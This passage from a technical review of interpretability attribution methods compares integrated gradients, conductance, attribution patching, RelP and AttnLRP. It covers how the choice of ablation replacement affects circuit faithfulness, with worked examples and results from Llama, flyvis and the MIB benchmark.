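| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting either neuron to zero makes the output zero, a drop of 1. Someone who wants to predict that drop should use IG-activations with each neuron moved alone, or attribution patching at x = 1. With either method, the two neurons' scores add up to 2 although the output is only 1, because the output depends on both neurons together and removing both lowers it no more than removing one.

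Conductance is suited to dividing the output of 1 among the neurons that produced it as the input changed. Its score of 1/3 for y₁ poorly predicts the effect of removing y₁, but conductance isn't meant to predict that. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw this difference in an image classifier, where the effects of removing single filters correlated at 0.92 with gradient × activation and at 0.79 with conductance. They had expected removing one filter at a time to favour the gradient. IG-inputs is harder to justify because its scores leave 1/6 of the output unassigned and don't predict the drop in output from removing either neuron. Its main use is as an approximation to conductance.

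Integrating the gradient as a single neuron moves from its baseline activation to its actual one gives exactly the resulting change in output. With enough steps, IG-activations for one neuron therefore gives the same score as activation patching. Attribution patching matches both here only because the product y₁y₂ is linear in each neuron. If the output were capped at 0.5, so that F = min(y₁y₂, 0.5), removing either neuron would lower it by 0.5. IG-activations would still give 0.5, but attribution patching at x = 1 would give 0 because the output is saturated there.

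Getting this exact match means scoring each neuron separately, which with ten steps takes more runs than patching it once. IG-activations therefore saves time only if many neurons share a run. Marks and colleagues note that neurons can do so if none of them depends on another. But a program that moves all of a layer's neurons together computes something different. The two neurons' activations then move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and each neuron gets 1/2. The name "IG-activations" can therefore refer to a prediction of single ablations or to a way of dividing up the output, depending on the implementation.

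The last two rows of the table show that attribution patching also depends on which run supplies the gradient. At x = 0 both neurons are zero, so both gradients are zero. This is correct for predicting the effect of pasting one neuron's actual activation into the baseline run, since 1 × 0 is still 0. Which run to use depends on whether the aim is to find the components a behaviour needs or those that are enough to restore it. Li and Subramani take the gradient on the corrupted prompt because they paste activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run. Arora and colleagues add that the edge versions of IG-inputs and attribution patching differ even at a single step, because IG-inputs then takes its gradient on the counterfactual prompt, while attribution patching uses the original.

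The number of steps also affects the scores. With ten evenly spaced points ending at the input, the step-by-step recipe for conductance gives 0.385 and 0.715 in the example, for a total of 1.1, which is 10% too high.

Even exact conductance scores don't always add up to the change in a transformer's output. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that they do for any single hidden layer, but their proof assumes that the input affects the output only through that layer's neurons. A transformer's residual stream also carries information past each MLP block. For example, if a neuron computes y = 2x and the output is y + x, then moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 3, but the neuron's conductance is only 2 because the remaining 1 bypasses it.

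Researchers also use these formulas to score the connections in a circuit. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sending component's activation by the gradient at the receiving component's input. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) examined one such connection along a straight path and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. It replaced the straight path with one that moves at each step in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output for the corrupted activation, and reports circuits up to 17.7% more faithful. But its formula multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, as IG-inputs does. On a curved path, this product no longer gives the path integral, so the scores may not add up to the whole change in output.

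### Backward rules for normalisation, attention and gates

All of these formulas use the true gradient. LRP replaces it with rules for each type of layer, which can save a lot of computation. Shrikumar and colleagues found that the rule-based method DeepLIFT took about 15 seconds in one comparison, while conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds, although they note that better batching would speed up conductance.

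Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, and Arora and colleagues developed RelP, the version of attribution patching that uses such rules, at about the same time. Its score is

RelP = [y(1) − y(0)] × [∂F_rep/∂y at input x]

Here F_rep is the output of a replacement model, which computes exactly the same values as the original model in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it treats some of those values as constants, so no attribution flows through them. Like attribution patching, the method takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

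The first value to freeze is the normalisation factor. Before each attention or MLP block, a Llama model applies RMSNorm, which divides the numbers in the residual stream by their root mean square. For the list (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, so the first number becomes 0.85. Doubling both numbers would also double the divisor, leaving this result unchanged. Its gradient × input scores therefore sum to zero, with 0.54 for the first number and −0.54 for the second.

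This cancellation is a problem for a method that is supposed to preserve total credit. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) puts the loss at about 99% for a related operation, LayerNorm. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed treating the normalisation factor as a constant. With the divisor fixed at 3.54, the first number scores 0.85 and the second scores 0, so no credit disappears.

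Freezing the divisor also leaves out a real effect. Setting the second number to zero shrinks the divisor and raises the first number's output from 0.85 to 1.41, so the second number was lowering the result by 0.57. The true gradient gives −0.54, which is close, while the frozen rule gives 0. For the first number, the frozen rule is exactly right and the true gradient is too low.

The second frozen quantity is the attention pattern, the set of weights an attention head gives to earlier tokens. The head computes these weights by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one and applying softmax. It then uses them to average a third set of numbers, called values. *XAI for Transformers* also treats the pattern as a constant, so all the credit goes to the values and none to the queries and keys.

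In "The secretaries near the cars have", an attention head at "cars" may need to attend to the subject, "secretaries". If a neuron contributes only by directing that head's attention to the right noun, it gets no credit through that head when the attention pattern is frozen, even though removing the neuron could change the verb the model predicts.

AttnLRP, the version of LRP by Achtibat and colleagues, splits credit equally between the values and the attention pattern, then passes the pattern's half to the queries and keys through a linear approximation of softmax. RelP freezes the pattern instead.

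Which treatment does better depends on the test. AttnLRP did better in Achtibat and colleagues' tests, which removed words in order of their scores. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, instead compared scores with the effect of masking one word at a time in BERT. On short film reviews, the frozen pattern gave a correlation of 0.52 and AttnLRP 0.22, but on longer reviews the two were almost equal. They suspect that the linear approximation of softmax lowers AttnLRP's correlation. When several inputs to softmax are large but similar, the pattern is nearly flat, so changing one of them slightly has little effect, but removing a word entirely could have a large one.

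The third frozen value is σ(z) in the SiLU function, SiLU(z) = z × σ(z), which many transformers use in their MLP blocks. Here σ(z) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with z. At z = 1 the output is 0.73, but gradient × input gives z a score of 0.93. Freezing σ(z) at 0.73 gives z a score of 0.73, the same as the output. AttnLRP gets the same result by passing all the credit from the function's output to its only input.

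| Operation | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | freeze the divisor | pass the credit straight through, with the same effect |
| SiLU | freeze σ(z) | pass the credit straight through, with the same effect |
| Attention pattern | freeze it, so all the credit goes to the values | send half the credit through the pattern to queries and keys |
| Product of two branches | half the credit to each branch | half the credit to each branch |

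A reader can't tell from the name LRP alone which of these rules a study used. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers applied LRP rules only inside attention blocks and left out redistribution through MLP blocks. That omission would especially affect scores for MLP neurons.

### The half rule

The MLP blocks of Llama and many other recent models are gated. Each neuron multiplies two branches, both of which read the same residual stream. The gate branch passes through SiLU and the other branch does not. With σ frozen at 0.5, a simple example is

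h = 0.5 × (2x) × (3x)

The neuron computes h = 3x², so its activation at x = 1 is 3. Its gradient is 6x, so gradient × input is 6, twice the activation. The score doubles because x contributes through both branches, and gradient × input counts the whole product once for each branch. The half rule divides the gradient by 2, which brings the score back to 3.

Arora and colleagues prove that the same factor applies to any such block. Once σ is frozen, doubling the input multiplies the activation by four, and gradient × input always equals twice the output for functions with this property. Without the half rule, the error would double at each gated block, so credit that passed through ten of them would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times too large. This would favour neurons in early layers.

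The rule preserves the total, but an analyst may instead want to estimate the effect of removing each neuron. Suppose two earlier neurons, a and b, feed the two branches, so that h = 0.5 × (2a) × (3b) with a = b = 1. The half rule gives each neuron a score of 1.5, but removing either one lowers h by 3, as the true gradient predicts. As in the two-neuron example, scores that divide a product among its factors can't also equal the effect of removing each factor.

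These rules also have a hidden baseline of zero. Achtibat and colleagues derive the normalisation rule by expanding the function around zero, and one of their derivations of the equal split uses the Shapley value with a baseline of zero. The proof that RelP scores add up to the output multiplies each input by its coefficient, which amounts to comparing the input with zero. But analysts often use RelP with a counterfactual prompt as the baseline. The change in each input is then measured from the counterfactual prompt, while the backward rule still uses a slope measured from zero. If a SiLU input falls from 2 on the counterfactual prompt to 1 on the actual one, the output falls by 1.03. RelP multiplies the change of −1 by the frozen factor of 0.73 and predicts a fall of only 0.73.

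### Equal functions with unequal scores

LRP's rules for transformers also lack implementation invariance. You et al. demonstrate this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24 and each multiplication splits relevance equally between its two factors. If a network first multiplies x₁ by x₂, x₃ gets 12 and x₁ and x₂ get 6 each. If it first multiplies x₂ by x₃, x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

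| Order of multiplication | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| all three at once | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The last row follows from the general form of the rule in AttnLRP, which gives each of N factors 1/N of the credit. Setting any one of the three inputs to zero lowers the output by 24, whatever the order.

You and colleagues then built two small attention networks to classify handwritten digits, with the same weights and outputs but a different order of matrix multiplication. AttnLRP scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79, while IG scores matched exactly. But IG scores correlated at −0.37 with the effects of setting single pixels to zero, and AttnLRP's correlations were close to zero. Implementation invariance therefore prevents one kind of arbitrary difference but does not make the scores accurate. The networks had no softmax, which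 in an ordinary transformer comes between the two multiplications and prevents such a direct test.

Neurons are part of a model's implementation, so someone studying one released model may reasonably not mind that a rewritten version would get different scores. But even for that one model, the scores depend on how the analyst divides the calculation into steps, and the model's outputs can't show which division is right.

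A better defence is that Arora and colleagues use the replacement model only to choose neurons and run their final tests on the original model. If the rules pick unimportant neurons, those tests should show it. For example, they used RelP to find neurons that helped Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answer questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Changing the strength of one high-scoring neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. That result doesn't depend on the half rule or the frozen gates being correct.

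The defence supports the claim that the selected neurons matter. It doesn't show that a neuron scoring 0.4 matters twice as much as one scoring 0.2, and it doesn't rule out that another rule would have found a different set that works equally well.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama

Arora and colleagues compared units and scoring rules on a subject-verb agreement task from Marks and colleagues. They ran it on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence structures. They paired each sentence with a counterfactual version that switched the relevant noun from singular to plural or vice versa.

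| Structure | Sentence and correct verb | Counterfactual and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

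For each structure, they computed attribution scores on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the k highest-scoring units and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs. During the test, they replaced the activation of every unit outside the circuit with its average over the dataset. With m as the logit difference between the two verb forms, they calculated

faithfulness = (m with the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

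"With nothing" means every unit has its average activation. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with nothing and 3.3 with the circuit, faithfulness is 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. A perfect circuit scores 1. They also calculated the same ratio after ablating the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should give 0. They call this "completeness", but it is unrelated to the axiom about scores adding up.

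The first comparison used IG-activations and changed only the unit. In that comparison, circuits made of MLP activations (the blocks' hidden values) were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs.

A likely reason is that each hidden value passes through its own nonlinear function, which encourages single hidden values to take on distinct roles during training. Arora and colleagues make this argument and contrast hidden values with outputs, where no function acts on one coordinate at a time. A single active neuron in Llama 3.1 8B also writes to 4,096 output coordinates, so its effect is one item in a list of hidden values but may be spread over thousands of items in a list of outputs.

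The score distribution fits this explanation. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more outliers, so a few high-scoring units could account for more of the behaviour. The highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread more evenly through the model.

The second comparison changed the scoring rule from IG to RelP. Under IG, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents with similar performance, but RelP closed this gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, counting a neuron separately at each token position. The model has 458,752 neurons per position. RelP improved the results only slightly for SAEs on MLP outputs and not at all for SAEs on the residual stream, so the choice of rule affected how neurons compared with SAE latents as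 well as the scores themselves.

These findings held when Arora and colleagues computed the scores without counterfactual sentences, using zero as the baseline for each unit. MLP activations still gave much smaller circuits than the other neuron-based units, and RelP still needed fewer neurons than IG. The same was true when they replaced the activations outside the circuit with zero instead of their average. Activations also gave smaller circuits than outputs in two Gemma 2 models, again by a factor of about 100 in the smaller model.

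The rules also matter for connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues compared two versions of RelP. One let credit pass from one neuron to another through the MLP blocks in between, which measures the total effect. The other blocked those routes and measured only the direct effect. The direct-effect version did better, reaching over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections.

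These results weaken an earlier argument for SAEs. In the 2024 experiments by Marks and colleagues on Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 SAE latents and error terms explained most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. They acknowledged that the error terms, which contain everything an SAE fails to reconstruct, made the comparison unfair. They also counted coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream as neurons, and scored them with IG. The belief that circuits of neurons are not sparse therefore rested partly on these two choices.

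The newer evidence comes from short sentences built on templates and concerns the size of a circuit more than how easily people can understand it. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. RelP's advantage may also be smaller for larger units. When they scored connections between attention heads and whole MLP blocks on *MIB*, a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), RelP only matched plain attribution patching on average.

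## Attribution scores compared with measured interventions

If a network has few enough components, a researcher can ablate each one in turn and record how much the output changes. The researcher can then check any attribution method's scores against these measured effects, including the scores of components the method ranked low.

The list is a standard only for the replacement value used for each component. Suppose connections A and B each send a signal to the same unit, and the output is the sum of the two signals.

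| | Connection A | Connection B |
|---|---|---|
| Signal on the test input | 10 | 3 |
| Average signal on other inputs | 10 | 1 |
| Signal on a counterfactual input | 9 | 3 |
| Effect of replacing it with zero | 10 | 3 |
| Effect of replacing it with the average | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of replacing it with the counterfactual signal | 1 | 0 |

A matters more than B if the replacement is zero but less if it is the average, even though all six effects are exact. Zero replacement measures whether the output depends on the signal at all, mean replacement whether it depends on what is particular to this input, and counterfactual replacement whether it depends on the difference between two inputs. As with deletion tests on images, scores that are perfect for one type of replacement can look poor when judged by another.

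### Earlier findings on the type of ablation

Researchers had already run into this problem when testing circuits by ablating everything outside them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation could greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score. They concluded that these scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

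One reason is that the replacement partly defines the task. Mueller and colleagues use the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary". If the counterfactual prompt swaps a name for a random one, the circuit only has to favour the correct name over the random one. With zero replacement, the components outside the circuit supply no context, so the circuit must also establish that a name should come next.

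In *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability*, also from 2024, Li and Janson instead proposed using the constant that reduces the model's performance least. Suppose that a neuron's value is 4 on nine inputs out of ten and 14 on the tenth, and that the model's error equals the distance between the replacement and the true value. Replacing the neuron with zero gives an average error of 5, and replacing it with its mean, 5, gives 1.8. The best constant is 4, with an average error of 1. That error remains because the neuron can no longer vary, while the extra error under the other replacements comes from inserting a worse value. But the best constant depends on the dataset and on how the researcher measures performance.

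### A fly-vision network with every connection ablated

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured how much a mismatch between scores and ablations matters. The experiments use flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system that other researchers had trained to estimate motion in film clips. Anatomical wiring maps determine which of its 64 cell types connect to each other. The model has about 45,000 neurons, but all contacts from one cell type to another share a single adjustable strength, so there are only 604 classes of connection, few enough to ablate one by one.

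Dhawan used ten trained versions of the model and two behaviours. The first is the model's response to moving stripes. The second is its response to stripes that swap light and dark as they move, which the models register as motion in the opposite direction. The effect of a connection is the fraction of the response that disappears when its signal is replaced in one of three ways:

- with zero
- with its average over six other films, in which the stripes move in different directions (the held-out mean)
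- with its signal during the other behaviour, frame by frame (the counterfactual)

The three replacements gave 36,240 measured effects in total. Dhawan ran every ablation three times, and the 20 most important connections were the same each time.

The measured effects themselves depended heavily on the replacement. On average, only 6.6 connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements for the first behaviour, and only 5.3 for the second, so no single ranking could have matched all three lists.

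Dhawan then compared the measurements with scores from edge attribution patching (EAP) and from IG. Some scores were for zero ablation and others were for the replacement used in the test. For EAP, the zero version multiplies each connection's strength by its gradient. The version matched to the replacement also subtracts the estimated effect of the signal that the replacement puts back, so connection A in the example above would get 10 − 10 = 0 for mean replacement.

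| Method | Scores built for | Judged against | Rank correlation, first behaviour | Rank correlation, second behaviour | AUROC | Share of top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | zero | zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| EAP | zero | held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| EAP | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| EAP | zero | counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
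| EAP | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| IG | zero | zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| IG | zero | held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| IG | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| IG | zero | counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
| IG | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

Dhawan compared EAP scores with the measured effects of mean replacement. The rank correlation averaged 0.126 for scores built for zero ablation and 0.872 for scores built for mean replacement. The gap remained among connections with large measured effects, where the correlations were 0.132 and 0.783, so it doesn't come from the many connections with effects close to zero, whose order means little.

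The match mattered less for finding the most important connections. AUROC is the chance that a connection from the true top 20 gets a higher score than one from outside it. For EAP under mean replacement, matching raised it only from 0.933 to 0.970. Both values make the scores look better than they would be in practice, because 584 connections lie outside the top 20. About 18 of those outrank a typical member of the top 20 at an AUROC of 0.970, compared with about 39 at 0.933. Even the matched EAP scores placed only about 13 of the true top 20 in their own top 20, and the mismatched scores placed about 10.

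IG agreed less well with the measured effects than EAP did, although it used 20 gradients along a path instead of one. This is probably because its path changes all 604 connections together, while each ablation changes only one. The earlier example of the product of two neurons showed the same difference between dividing up an output and predicting single ablations. IG's especially low correlation of 0.118 also comes from the less reliable behaviour. In six of the ten models, the second response was at most about 2% as large as the first, and dividing by such a small number can make the measured effects unstable.

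Flyvis is a small network with no attention layers, and one of its connection classes stands for many contacts between neurons, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a language model. But a score built for zero ablation leaves out the replacement signal in any network, so the error should be greatest where components carry large signals that hardly vary between inputs.

### Why attribution patching misses components

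Even when an attribution score and an intervention use the same replacement, estimating a large change from a gradient can cause error. In 2024, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in language models and found two situations in which an important component can get an attribution score near zero.

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate the effect of an intervention when attention is saturated. Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's, so softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.998. On the counterfactual prompt the difference is −6, so patching the head's query reduces that weight to 0.002. Attribution patching estimates this change from the slope of softmax at the original difference of 6, where the curve is almost flat. It multiplies the slope, about 0.0025, by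 the change of −12 and predicts a fall of only 0.03, when the real fall is 0.995. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly for patched queries and keys, and using the gradient only for the later layers.

The second problem is cancellation. Suppose that a component raises the output by 1.0 directly but lowers it by 0.6 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.4. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as −1.0 instead of −0.6, the estimated total is zero and the component appears to have no effect. The correction repeats the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. Blocking the later layer in this example gives an estimate of 1.0, so the average is no longer near zero. The improved method, AtP*, includes both corrections and takes more computation.

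### Why accurate single effects can give a poor circuit

Even a complete list of single ablations doesn't show how components work together. Dhawan kept only the highest-ranked connections, set the others to zero, and checked whether the model still gave roughly the right response on at least six of eight clips. The median number of connections needed was 320 of 604 when they were ranked by measured effect, 320 when ranked by IG, and all 604 when ranked by EAP, although EAP had predicted the single-ablation effects better than IG.

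A poorly chosen replacement can also make a circuit look much smaller than it is. When Dhawan replaced the connections outside the circuit with their average signal on the same clip, a search reached the target in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The replacement signals carried information about the clip into the network, which is why the main experiments took their averages from other films.

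The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) by Mueller and colleagues tests whole circuits in language models. Its tasks include completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, two-digit arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours (MCQA) and school science (ARC). A circuit consists of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, and activations from a counterfactual prompt replace everything outside it. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

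CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a fraction k of the connections. A higher CPR is better. CMD is the average distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

A random ranking has a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits usually have a faithfulness near 0 until they contain half the connections, and faithfulness then rises to 1 for the full model. The first half of the range adds about 0.5 to CMD and the second half adds about 0.25. Circuits with up to 10% of the connections cover only a tenth of the range, so CMD depends little on the small circuits that researchers most want to find.

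Arora and colleagues tabulated these CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Names | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, mean replacement | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP, counterfactual replacement | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP with IG-inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| EAP with IG-activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
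| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The first two rows use the same method with different replacements, and the replacement that matches the one used in the test does better on every task. The gap can be larger in other models. On the names task in GPT-2, EAP scored 0.29 with mean replacement, 0.30 with an approximation of optimal ablation, and 0.03 with counterfactual replacement (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark itself uses counterfactual replacement. The result is not evidence that counterfactual scores are better for other purposes.

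Averaging gradients along a path did not improve Llama's average CMD, where lower is better. EAP, which uses a single gradient, scored 0.08, while the two IG versions scored 0.10 and 0.16. On the hard science questions, the CMD for IG-activations was twice that for EAP. But for Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, path averaging reduced CMD on the names task from 0.15 to 0.02 or 0.01, depending on the version, and IG-inputs generally did best across the benchmark. Path averaging can correct for saturation, but a better estimate of each connection's effect doesn't guarantee a better circuit.

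Exact activation patching of single connections achieved the best CMD for GPT-2 on the names task, 0.02, but scored 0.49 for Qwen, much worse than the estimate from a single gradient. In a model that Mueller and colleagues had trained to use a known circuit, exact patching found the circuit's connections with an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random scores and 0.81 for IG-activations. They suggest two possible reasons. Exact patching is so slow that they used fewer examples, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

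### Learning scores from interventions on many components

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, address the second problem by learning scores from interventions on many components at once. The method starts with equal scores and repeats four steps:

1. It picks at random how many components to keep.
2. It turns the current scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to this number.
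3. It runs the model with each component's activation blended between its normal and counterfactual values. A higher weight keeps more of the normal value.
4. It adjusts the scores by gradient descent so that the model favours the original answer more strongly.

Because the number of components varies, the scores form a single ranking for circuits of every size. Arora, Acharya and colleagues prove that the first step of training is closely related to integrated gradients and, with a simple optimiser, equals a reweighted version of it on average. Further training accounts for how components work together. The resulting scores are neither complete nor linear, so the impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to them.

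The method leads MIB's public ranking with a CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1. A score of 5.6 means the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the full model does, partly because they leave out components that work against it. The method is therefore useful for finding components that promote an answer, but its circuits do not closely match the model's behaviour. Its training objective also closely resembles what CPR measures, which gives it an advantage over methods that only estimate single effects.

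Arora, Acharya and colleagues added a measure called compactness to give small circuits more weight. It is the share of examples for which the circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. They used both measures on four arithmetic tasks with Llama 3.1 8B: plain addition, and arithmetic with months, weekdays and hours. The table gives the range across the four tasks.

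| Units and measure | Gradient × input | IG | Matryoshka attribution | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, CPR | 0.14 | 0.91–1.20 | 1.26–1.89 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, compactness | 0.02 | 0.47–0.52 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.02–0.03 |
| MLP neurons, CPR | 1.00–1.60 | 0.99–1.41 | 4.41–8.21 | 0.24–0.26 |
| MLP neurons, compactness | 0.27–0.38 | 0.49–0.55 | 0.46–0.52 | 0.02 |

For whole heads and blocks, gradient × input did no better than a random ranking on any of these tasks, while IG worked well. This failure depends on both the task and the unit. On subject-verb agreement, the two methods had almost the same CPR. For neurons, gradient × input matched IG on CPR but was clearly behind on compactness, so it would have been a poor choice for finding a small set of neurons. Matryoshka attribution had by far the highest CPR for neurons, but IG was about as good or slightly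 better on compactness.

On MIB's own tasks, the methods disagreed mainly about MLP blocks and largely agreed about attention heads. The number of IG steps also mattered a lot for whole components. The average CPR on the validation set was 0.82 with five steps, the number MIB uses, 1.30 with ten, and 1.29 with 30. For Qwen on the names task, five steps gave 0.25, the same as random, and ten gave 1.37. Scores for connections were less sensitive, rising from 1.56 with five steps to 1.61 with ten, so too few steps probably don't explain why path averaging failed to help with Llama's connections.

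By contrast, conductance and IG-inputs performed almost equally well, with average CPRs of 0.83 and 0.82 at five steps. Arora, Acharya and colleagues suggest this is because activations change at a fairly steady rate along the path.

They also ranked components by exact single interventions. Pasting one counterfactual activation into the normal run gave an average CPR of about 1.15, lower than IG with ten steps. Pasting one normal activation into the counterfactual run gave only 0.28, barely above random. The second score could be this low if the answer depends on several components together, since restoring any one of them would then have almost no effect.

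The corrections in AtP* made little difference here, changing CPR by at most 0.03 in the eight combinations of model and task with results for both versions. One likely reason is that these tests score whole heads, while the softmax correction applies to separate queries and keys. Gradient × input and attribution patching differed more, although they should be the same method. *Matryoshka Attribution* reports them separately, with CPRs of 0.25 for gradient × input and 0.77 for attribution patching for GPT-2 on the names task. The two implementations must therefore differ in some way that the shared formula doesn't specify.

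## Whether different methods and repeated runs find the same components

Two methods can find different components even if each method's components matter when ablated. The overlap between their lists is hard to interpret unless we know how much random lists of the same kind would overlap, and how much one method's lists overlap when it is run on different data. Studies rarely report both, but the numbers they do report are often enough to estimate what is missing.

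### Two methods on six tasks

Li and Subramani compared RelP with EAP-IG, which uses the IG-inputs formula, on five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the names task about Mary and John, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. Each task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples.

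The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLP blocks and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG circuits of heads and MLP blocks for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56. Changing the method therefore altered the heads and MLP blocks in the circuit more than changing the task did.

The overlap of 0.23 is above the roughly 0.05 expected by chance for two random selections of 10%, but that chance level ignores component type. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits, and each model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contained 22 of those blocks, chosen at random, would have an overlap index of about 0.73. The overlap of 0.62 to 1.00 between tasks in these models is therefore weak evidence that the tasks share a mechanism.

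MLP blocks also inflate the agreement between methods. On the addition task, the EAP-IG circuit for Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks and the RelP circuit contains 25 of them. The 25 shared blocks would give an index of 0.32 even if the circuits had no attention heads in common.

For neurons, an index of 0.16 is well above chance. Few neurons recur across examples, so the circuits are small. In Gemma 2 2B, the average EAP-IG circuit has 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons, and two random sets of that size would have an index of about 0.005.

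Sampling noise probably explains little of the disagreement. In a sample of 1,000 examples, a unit whose true recurrence rate is 55% would fall below the 50% cutoff less than one time in a thousand. Differences between the methods are a more likely cause. Li and Subramani's version of RelP estimates which components would restore the answer, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the corrupted and clean prompts. They also used only five steps for EAP-IG, which was too few for whole components in the experiments with Matryoshka attribution.

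### Blocks that recur and neurons that are specific

Li and Subramani also measured how consistently each method selects the same units across examples. Their measure, reuse, is the share of the units selected for one example that belong to the task's circuit. If a method selects 100 neurons for one question and 4 of them are selected for at least half of all questions, reuse is 4%.

| Measure | EAP-IG, components | RelP, components | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
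|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Damage beyond the random control, as a share of normal accuracy | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
| Specificity gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Neuron reuse of 3.9% is low but above chance. If the method picked 10% of neurons at random for each example, essentially none would recur in half of the examples. Raising the cutoff for recurrence from 50% to 85% of examples reduces neuron reuse to effectively zero, while mean component reuse under EAP-IG is still 60.8%.

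The second row compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set from outside it. This control matters because removing any large set of components does some damage. The random set should match the circuit's size and mix of heads and MLP blocks, but this is impossible for some EAP-IG component circuits. When the addition circuit contains every MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B, none are left for the control. The 56% may therefore partly reflect the damage from removing MLP blocks in general. Neuron circuits leave plenty of other neurons to draw from, so their control is more convincing.

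The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when the other five tasks' circuits are ablated. For EAP-IG components the gap is close to zero, so ablating another task's circuit does about as much harm as ablating the task's own. For neurons, ablating the task's own circuit does far more harm than ablating another task's. The contrast remained when Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average instead of zero, with gaps of 1.6 points for EAP-IG components and 36.1 for EAP-IG neurons.

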